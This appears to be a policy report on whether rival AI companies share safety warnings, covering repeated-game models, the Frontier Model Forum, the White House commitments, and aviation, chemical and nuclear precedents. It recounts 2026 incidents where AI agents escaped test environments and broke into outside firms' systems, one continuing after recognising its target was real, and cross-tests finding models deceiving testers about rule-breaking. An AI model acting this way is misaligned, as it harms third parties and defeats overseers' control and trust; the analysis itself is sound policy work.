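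Forcing the firms to share would lower total costs for both but would not always improve security. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared knowledge cuts its own spending so much that its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. An AI company might similarly run fewer tests because it trusts a rival's results.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the organisation running the exchange could charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared and spent as they should. Each firm would then care about everyone's losses as much as its own, and if all of them behaved well, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. This would be difficult to copy in AI, because someone would have to measure the harm, and the worst disasters would cost more than any company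 could pay.

### How long would an exchange last?

The firms in that model make their choice only once, but AI companies can exchange warnings repeatedly. This gives a company a reason to send its own warnings, since it might stop receiving them from others if it doesn't.

A simple repeated game shows when this is enough. In each period, a firm gains b from its rival's report and loses c by sharing its own. The loss includes staff time, legal risk and whatever advantage the report gives the rival. If either firm withholds its report, the exchange ends for good. The discount factor, δ, is how much a firm values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

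A firm that keeps sharing gets b − c in every period, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats gets b once and nothing afterwards. Firms therefore keep sharing if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is at least b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor must be at least one third for the firms to share. If it is one half, sharing is worth 4 and cheating is worth 3, so the firms do better by sharing. If it is one quarter, sharing is worth only about 2.7, so they do better by cheating. Even patient firms might not share, because if each expects the other to stay silent, neither gains by sharing first.

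Future reports are worth less if the race might end soon, perhaps because one company automates its research and no longer needs anything from the others. If the race has a probability q of ending before the next exchange, the discount factor shrinks from δ to δ(1 − q). A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep sharing if q were 10%, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If q were 70%, the discount factor would fall to 0.27 and sharing would stop. And if both firms knew which exchange would be the last, neither would share in it, so neither would have a reason to share in the one before, and so on back to the first.

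Exchanges of warnings survive this pressure much better when sharing does the sender little harm. In the example with c = 1, the exchange holds until q reaches about 63%. If c is 2.5 instead, because the report reveals something useful to a competitor, the exchange breaks down once q passes about 7%. Companies that expected the race to end soon would therefore stop sharing news of their progress long before they stopped sharing jailbreaks.

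Frequent exchanges also help, because rivals can notice cheating sooner. If the race has a 50% chance of ending within a year, it has only about a 6% chance of ending in any given month. A company whose rivals would notice cheating within a month therefore has much more to lose by cheating than one that could cheat unnoticed for a year.

But it is hard to notice when a company withholds warnings. A company that sends none might be hiding something or might have found nothing, and its rivals can't punish it if they can't tell which. Embedded evaluators could help them tell. In a larger group, ending the exchange to punish one company would also hurt every honest member. A private forum can avoid this by expelling only the company that cheated. A company that publishes its warnings can't threaten to cut off a cheat, because it can't stop anyone from reading them.

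### When a safety fact is also a product secret

Sharing some safety information would put a company at a disadvantage because it would improve a rival's product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts that researchers developed RLHF for alignment, but that it also turned language models into usable chatbots and helped to make AI companies profitable. A company that shared a similar discovery today would also be helping its rivals to improve their products.

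Methods of monitoring a model can have the same problem. Suppose a company finds a way to catch its AI agents using computing power for tasks that nobody authorised. Such use could be an early sign of dangerous behaviour, but it also wastes money, so a rival that copied the method would get a cheaper service as well as a safer one. If the method works by reading activity inside the model, a useful description of it also has to include some of the model's design. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people at self-driving car companies had a similar fear, that the way they collected, stored and labelled crash data would show competitors how their machine-learning systems worked.

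Evaluation results can reveal that a company is ahead, as can a warning about its model's ability to help with pathogens, and more detailed results reveal more. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model completes 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, when the best public model completes 35%, they learn roughly how far ahead it is. If it says only that the model has passed an agreed danger level, they learn that it is ahead, but not by how much.

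Sorting information by topic therefore doesn't work very well, since information about monitoring or evaluations can include both warnings and trade secrets. Sorting it by level of detail is more promising, because a company can usually describe a failure without revealing how it found or fixed it. The categories that Frontier Model Forum members have agreed to share fit this pattern, since each is a type of problem. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to include fixes, such as techniques for aligning or controlling a model. Leaving out fixes makes the agreement easier to sign, but a company that receives a warning may have to work out the fix alone.

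### Should companies publish their safety research?

AI companies leave some of their safety research unpublished, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for holding back important work for commercial reasons. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that works but is too expensive to use, to avoid questions about why it isn't using it. A rival could then release a model that the unpublished technique would have made safer, and outside researchers could waste months on a problem that a company has already solved.

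The evidence is mostly personal testimony, and it conflicts. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its work on existential risk, but warned that he may be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish work that described a policy problem without offering a solution.

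Google DeepMind staff need several colleagues' approval to publish and must hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, according to a Financial Times report that the essay cites. Two Anthropic researchers described having more freedom to publish and said that the effort of writing a paper was one of the main obstacles.

There are also legitimate reasons not to publish. Writing good papers takes time. Publishing a working jailbreak for a released model could help criminals, and early results can cause false alarms. Future models might learn to misbehave from papers about misbehaving AIs in their training data. Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, think findings that could speed up AI development should be shared only within a trusted network whose members promise not to use them for that.

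A more surprising defence of keeping safety techniques secret is that it might improve safety. If careful companies didn't share their techniques, a careless one would have to hire its own safety team. That team might understand the techniques better than if it had been given them, and paying for it would leave less money for building more capable models. This only works if something, such as regulation or pressure from customers, forces the careless company to take safety seriously, because otherwise it can do without the techniques.

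One commenter on the essay doubted that customers would reward an AI company for keeping its research on catastrophes secret. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a business has little reason to choose a supplier because it adds slightly less to the overall risk, but it cares a great deal about whether a model will delete its files. If this is right, AI companies have a stronger commercial motive to keep fixes for everyday failures secret than to do the same with research on catastrophic ones, and bad publicity may be the larger obstacle to sharing research on catastrophes.

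According to the essay, benign reasons probably explain most unpublished work, which seems a fair reading of such thin evidence. Many of those reasons are objections to publishing, which a private exchange between companies would avoid. Rivals could read about an alarming early result without its appearing in the newspapers or in the next model's training data. But private exchange would not satisfy everyone. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies developing powerful models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent, and that closed-door tests by a few chosen organisations are not enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent experts to scrutinise the companies' safety measures and the public to know what those measures are.

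### Ways of revealing less

A trusted intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum could pass on summaries instead of full reports. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very little is public about how the Forum's members share information. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the Forum protects secrets. Felstead also thinks companies could exchange technical expertise in more depth by dealing with each other directly. A summary may therefore protect a secret by leaving out the details that a rival's engineers need.

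Summaries also leak more when there are few companies. If an intermediary publishes the average test score of two companies, each can use its own score to work out the other's exactly. With six companies, five would have to pool their scores to work out the sixth's. But if the intermediary warns that "at least one member" has a model with a dangerous ability, every company that knows the model isn't its own will suspect the leading company.

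Removing the company's name from a report has the same weakness, because a description of a flaw in a video model released in May might fit only one company. Anonymity works better for flaws that many models share, which are also the most useful to report. It is not clear from the Forum's publications whether it removes names.

Delay is better at protecting a lead, because news of a training run is less useful to a rival once the model is on sale. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is one example, though it applies to published papers rather than warnings. Delaying a warning can defeat its purpose, since attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. A company could avoid this by sending a short warning immediately and the details months later.

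Companies can also let each other run tests on condition that neither side keeps the data. This addresses the tester's worry that the developer will train its next model on the test questions, making later scores meaningless, and the developer's worry that the tester will collect thousands of answers for distillation. Deleting the data reduces both dangers, but the tester still learns how capable the model is, and neither side can easily prove that it kept no copy. AI companies already sell services to businesses on similar terms, agreeing not to store the customer's prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, so rivals will sometimes grant access.

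Cryptography could let a company prove a narrow claim without showing the evidence. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing even one word of the document produces a completely different code. A company could publish the hash of a safety report today and the report itself next year, and everyone could check that it hadn't rewritten the report. Until then, rivals would learn only that some document existed. Software developers use hashes every day, so this would be easy and cost little.

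A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a company could prove that a model with secret weights scored below 20% on a particular test of dangerous capabilities. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes it impractical for routine use on the largest models. The proof also wouldn't show that the test was any good, or that the tested model was the one customers use.

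Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. Some AI chips have a sealed mode in which they run an agreed program, hide the data from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what they ran. Cloud companies sell this feature to customers with private data. A rival that relied on it would have to trust the chip's maker and hope nobody had found a way to bypass its protections. Using it to prove claims about frontier models to competitors is still at the research stage.

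Even a proof that reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves still reveals that claim, and a rival can combine several claims to estimate a secret. Suppose a company is willing to prove whether its training run used more or less compute than any figure a rival names. Each answer can halve the range of possibilities, so ten answers can narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. Companies that want to keep their compute secret would therefore have to agree on a few fixed thresholds beforehand and refuse to answer questions about any others.

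## Have companies kept their promises to share?

AI companies have been promising to share safety information since 2023. The evidence on whether they do is patchy, because a private warning between companies becomes public only if someone mentions it. Researchers have scored one set of promises, and the Frontier Model Forum has described its own exchange in general terms. Several accidents in 2026 also showed how quickly companies disclose bad news.

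### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In one of the eight commitments, the companies said they would share information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous or newly emerging capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. The researchers accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute much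 of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. This doesn't show that Forum membership raised their scores, since all six were also among the first seven companies to sign.

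Four of the indicators are about sharing:

- All 16 companies had joined a forum or other mechanism for sharing information.
- Nine shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shares information about risks.
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government.

On average, companies earned 53% of these points, but nearly half of the points they earned were for joining a group. Every company qualified through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members share information about risks there. Without the indicator for joining, the average falls to 37.5%.

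Some of the remaining points are weaker evidence than they look. Seven companies earned the point for belonging to a risk-sharing forum, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members didn't sign their sharing agreement until three months after the study's cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models, but these agreements don't show what the institute learned.

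A missing point doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, either. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything about their own conduct. A company could have warned its rivals every week and still scored zero because it hadn't made the warnings public, which might require the rivals' permission. The study measures public evidence of sharing, so it could overstate or understate how much companies share.

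Wang and colleagues describe an earlier review in *MIT Technology Review*, for which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the seven original signatories directly a year after they signed. Six replied. She found evidence of progress on technical measures such as watermarking, but less on information sharing. The companies had every reason to mention their successes, so this is slightly stronger evidence of weak progress on sharing than silence in their published documents.

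Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies should publish a report on what they have done. For information sharing, the report could simply list how many warnings a company sent and received, and how long each took to arrive. Rivals would learn almost nothing about the company's models from those figures.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has delivered

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement should be easier to judge, because it is only about sharing. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that the Forum still had the same six members and that all six were party to the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

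The most specific examples of sharing date from before the agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, so these examples are little evidence of whether companies share what they would rather keep private.

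The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the main account of what has happened since. According to the Forum, members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They have also shared "enhanced safety protocols", which suggests that they sometimes exchange fixes as well as warnings, although the agreement's three categories don't include fixes.

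The Forum has also used the exchange to develop shared tools for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. It has written guidance on these prompts in biology and cybersecurity and built datasets for testing how models handle them. Shared test questions might be more useful than many of the individual warnings, because a jailbreak may stop working within weeks.

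But the update doesn't state how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them, or whether anyone changed a model as a result. The Forum reports that the information has supported its members' efforts to improve safety, but outsiders can't check this. Meserole's testimony adds little and refers readers to the February update for details.

Meserole argued that channels like the Forum's should carry a few meaningful warnings rather than a large volume of information. That is a fair objection to judging the Forum by the number of warnings shared, since one about a dangerous capability may be more useful than 100 reports of minor jailbreaks. He also asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The Forum says its arrangements already ensure compliance with antitrust law, but his request suggests that legal doubts still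 limit what members tell each other.

The Forum has described the agreement without publishing its text, which leaves several important questions open:

- Does a member have to share what it finds? The Forum calls the agreement "voluntary" and says that it "enables" sharing, which sounds more like permission than a duty.
- How soon must a warning go out, if there is any deadline at all?
- Does the agreement cover unreleased models and accidents during testing?
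- Can the Forum expel a member that listens but never contributes?

The last question matters because an exchange lasts only if members lose something by staying silent, as the repeated game in the previous section showed. No public evidence shows that any member has tried to free ride, or that the Forum would notice if one did.

The best-documented exchange under the Forum is about distillation, where members have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate. OpenAI confirmed this exchange to reporters, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists one later publication, a May 2026 paper on how sharing differs from incident reporting, but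 no results from such a trial.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's models and publishing the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI checked how well Claude followed the right instructions when they conflicted and resisted jailbreaks, and whether it made up facts or schemed against its users. Anthropic checked whether OpenAI's models flattered users, would help with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight.

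According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

A rival has a stronger motive than an in-house team to find embarrassing faults, which could make it a good tester, but it also has a motive to choose tests on which its own models do well. One exercise is enough to show that two close competitors can examine each other's released models and publish what they find. It isn't enough to show which motive has the larger effect, or whether a rival tests models better than an independent evaluator would.

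OpenAI and Anthropic then discussed making the arrangement binding. The companies and their lawyers worked on a contract earlier in 2026, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean report on The Information's story. Each company would have had access to the other's commercially available models through the same kind of interface that customers use, and neither would have kept the other's data.

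It isn't clear what became of this contract. The Information reported in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal. According to SBS, a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan reported that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but he was relaying a podcast's summary of the coverage. Nobody has reported a signed contract, and the evidence that the companies abandoned the deal is weak.

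Ehsan suggests that legal liability could discourage companies from letting rivals test their models. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, anyone harmed by the model can use the warning as evidence in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". A company that never lets its rivals test its models avoids creating that evidence. This is a plausible reason for a company's lawyers to object, but there is no evidence that it stopped this deal.

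Testing under the proposed contract would probably not have caught the problem that made OpenAI rethink its safety measures. The July break-in involved an unreleased research model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was running both with weakened safeguards in its own test environment. Anthropic would have been testing the version customers use. Testing before release, as Musk proposes, would cover more of the danger, but it would also let a competitor see models before they come out.

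### How quickly did companies disclose the 2026 break-ins?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The incidents are a useful test of whether companies share information, because they were embarrassing and outsiders knew little about most of them.

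The incidents happened in three settings. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills for several AI companies, a configuration error left machines connected to the internet even though the models had been told they were offline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them went beyond the limits of the test.

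| Company and setting | Event (2026) | Discovery | Notice to victim or government | Company's publication | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own tests (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | No date given; the victim had already detected it | 21 July | The victim, on 16 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular | May | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | Victim notified, no date given | 4 August | OpenAI |
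| OpenAI, UK institute | Test began 25 July | Institute on 28 July; OpenAI on 3 August | The institute is a government body; no other notice dated | 4 August | OpenAI and the institute, on the same day |
| Anthropic, Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | Victims on 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta, Irregular | May | Late July, when Irregular told developers | No date given | 5 August | Unclear |
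| Google, Irregular | May | Late July, when Irregular told developers | No date given | 18 September | The press, it appears |

The dates of the attack on Hugging Face, its announcement and OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The other OpenAI dates come from the company's statements of 21 July, accepting responsibility for the break-in (OpenAI, 2026), and 4 August, describing the other two cases (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's dates come from its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the Irregular incidents to May, although Anthropic traces its earliest to April.

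Anthropic was the quickest to tell its victims, as far as the published dates show. It notified them three days after identifying the incidents and published its account three days after that. OpenAI published the Irregular case six days after hearing of it. Google had known about its case for about seven weeks when Bloomberg reported it and Google confirmed it. Google may have had a good reason to wait, such as an unfinished investigation, but none is apparent from the coverage.

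Meta's case shows that a disclosure can contain very little information. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes or summarizes a statement in which Meta blamed an error by Irregular and noted that other companies had reported similar incidents. The report gives no date for the break-in, its discovery or any notice to the victim. The Information published a story about the break-in at around the same time, so it is hard to tell whether Meta volunteered the news or was responding to reporters.

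Meta's comparison also suggests an advantage to disclosing after rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, so Meta could present its incident as another example of a known problem. Google had the same opportunity in August but didn't take it. Rivals' disclosures may make a company's own less embarrassing, but they weren't enough to get every company to disclose.

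Early disclosures were also incomplete. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts raised the total to four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A week after its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. Both companies corrected their own statements, which is better than waiting months to publish a complete one, but a company's first statement is likely to understate the problem.

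### One incident or several?

The contractor, Irregular, and its critics disagree about whether the break-ins count as one incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, first reported on 30 July, and were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

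Irregular's view is reasonable for engineers, because one repair would have fixed the environment for everyone. Woodward's is better for deciding whom to tell, because several organisations suffered break-ins and each needed to hear about its own. The models also behaved differently in Anthropic's three incidents. One carried on after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases, but a rival trying to understand its own models would want to know about all three.

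Irregular's position also shows a difficulty that any trusted intermediary might face. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the error had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said that it had already told the relevant developers, including Google, privately in late July, and that it had fixed the fault before the first public disclosure. It said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments, out of respect for their processes, which meant that the public had to wait for the slowest of the four companies.

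### Could earlier sharing have warned the others?

The events of late July are the clearest evidence so far that one company's disclosure can help its rivals. OpenAI published its statement about Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own tests for something similar on 23 July and had identified its three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had not known about the error. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too, so OpenAI's disclosure led to a warning about a separate incident of its own.

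This doesn't seem to have required a sharing agreement. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account mentions the Frontier Model Forum. A contractor's configuration error doesn't fit neatly into the Forum's three categories, since it is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. Members could perhaps have shared it as a capability of concern, because the Forum's examples include models acting autonomously, but the important fact was that someone had left a connection open.

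It is harder to say whether the companies could have warned each other sooner. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the error before late July, so for three months they had nothing to share. If Anthropic had noticed its first incident in April and told Irregular immediately, it might have prevented the break-ins in May, but that would have depended first on better monitoring and then on sharing. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked the test records more thoroughly.

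Neither Meta nor Google has said whether it noticed anything odd before Irregular contacted it. No published timeline is detailed enough to show which later break-ins an April warning would have prevented.

A faster warning about Hugging Face could only have helped the victims of the break-ins at Irregular find out sooner, because those break-ins had already happened weeks or months earlier. The detail in the warning also mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but Anthropic dates its own review to five days later, when OpenAI explained that the agent had come from a safety test.

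The UK institute's test is the only case in which a faster private warning might have arrived in time. The test began on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its incidents and five days before it published them. The institute later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was involved.

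A warning on 24 July might have persuaded the institute to set clearer limits or watch the test more closely. Or it might have changed nothing, because OpenAI had made its public statement four days earlier and the institute was deliberately providing internet access. The Forum's agreement, as signed in 2025, limited sharing to Forum members, and neither the institute nor Irregular is a member. The organisations running the most dangerous tests were therefore outside the companies' channel for warnings.

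OpenAI has since promised to bring government institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies together to improve how they run such tests, and to set clearer rules for notifying each other of incidents. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September, OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks.

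## How have competitors in other industries shared safety information?

In the United States, competing companies in aviation, chemicals, nuclear power and cybersecurity have had decades to work out how to warn each other of dangers. Their attempts have had mixed results.

### Aviation: protecting people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

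The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of mistakes and near misses, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA doesn't investigate or punish anyone. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA then alerts organisations that could fix the hazard and puts the most useful reports in a public database.

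People also have a selfish reason to report, because reporting can protect them from punishment. The FAA doesn't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as they have had no other violation in the past five years.

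The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight and the development of collision-warning systems. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

These reports come from individuals, but airlines also pool data through a separate FAA programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007 and now covers nearly all US commercial airline flights. Airlines contribute recordings from aircraft computers and safety reports from their staff. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data as a trusted intermediary. For example, an airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches with the industry average, but it can't look up a particular rival's rate. The FAA has agreed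 not to use the data for punishment.

It is hard to say how much safer ASIAS has made flying. The government and industry group that uses its findings often says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but most of that decade had passed before ASIAS began. Newer aircraft and new regulations also helped.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other there. The aviation regulator had the data it needed to see the danger, but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

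### Chemicals: a promise without sanctions

The chemical industry's main safety programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Investors became much more worried about accidents at other chemical companies. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents before and after Bhopal affected the share prices of 735 companies. An average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards.

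The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking to neighbours. Members also attended workshops where they could learn from each other. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association didn't expel any company for falling short in the programme's first decade.

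King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant, they added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the sum with the total expected for a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. They then measured how much each company improved on this measure from year to year.

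Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, with a standard error of 0.014, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. It was fairly small compared with the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, which was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the estimated gap grew to 0.070, but its standard error rose to 0.040, too large to rule out no effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

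Their figures for total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped direct public attention towards companies outside it. They also found that companies with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, perhaps because membership made them look respectable.

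That last finding creates a problem for the comparison, since a company might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at a company's other plants. If a company joins because it is under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons that have little to do with that plant's own emissions. They found that companies that struggled to cut pollution did tend to join, so an uncorrected comparison makes Responsible Care look worse than it should. Even with the correction, membership still raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% in the published version, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

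But Responsible Care may have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and uses a similar correction. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that the programme helped.

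A plausible reason for the difference is that companies already want to prevent their own explosions, so advice on how to do it is useful to them. Cutting legal pollution costs a company money and mostly benefits other people. If AI is similar, companies might readily act on a warning that their agents could escape and delete customers' files, but do less about dangers that mostly affect outsiders.

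Responsible Care also helped its members' reputations. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one company had a negligible effect on other companies' share prices. The effect shrank mainly for accidents at member companies, which they think was because the programme gave the public more information about its members. An AI safety exchange could similarly reassure investors without making models much safer.

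In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification. One reason, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, was that only 25% of the programme still went beyond what the law required, down from 87% in 1988. Certification became mandatory in 2005, but it doesn't seem to have made much difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). An auditor who checks that a company has a proper system for managing risks may not learn whether the risks have fallen.

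The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. But this doesn't show that the council's programme caused the difference, since the members are unusually large companies and may have been safer anyway.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The nuclear power industry had the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They feared that a second accident would shut down the whole industry. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from this remark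 and describes INPO's success as surprising.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and look for problems. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good practice looks like and take ideas home with them. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's leaders, but not with the public. Chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

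A poor grade is embarrassing for a plant's owner and can also raise its insurance premiums. The owners insure each other through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The company has good reason to consider them, because each owner would have to help pay for an accident at another's plant.

If peer pressure fails, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission an assessment it had made of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. The threat of going to the commission worked even though INPO rarely carried it out. Without that threat, a chief executive could have sat through an embarrassing meeting once a year and changed nothing.

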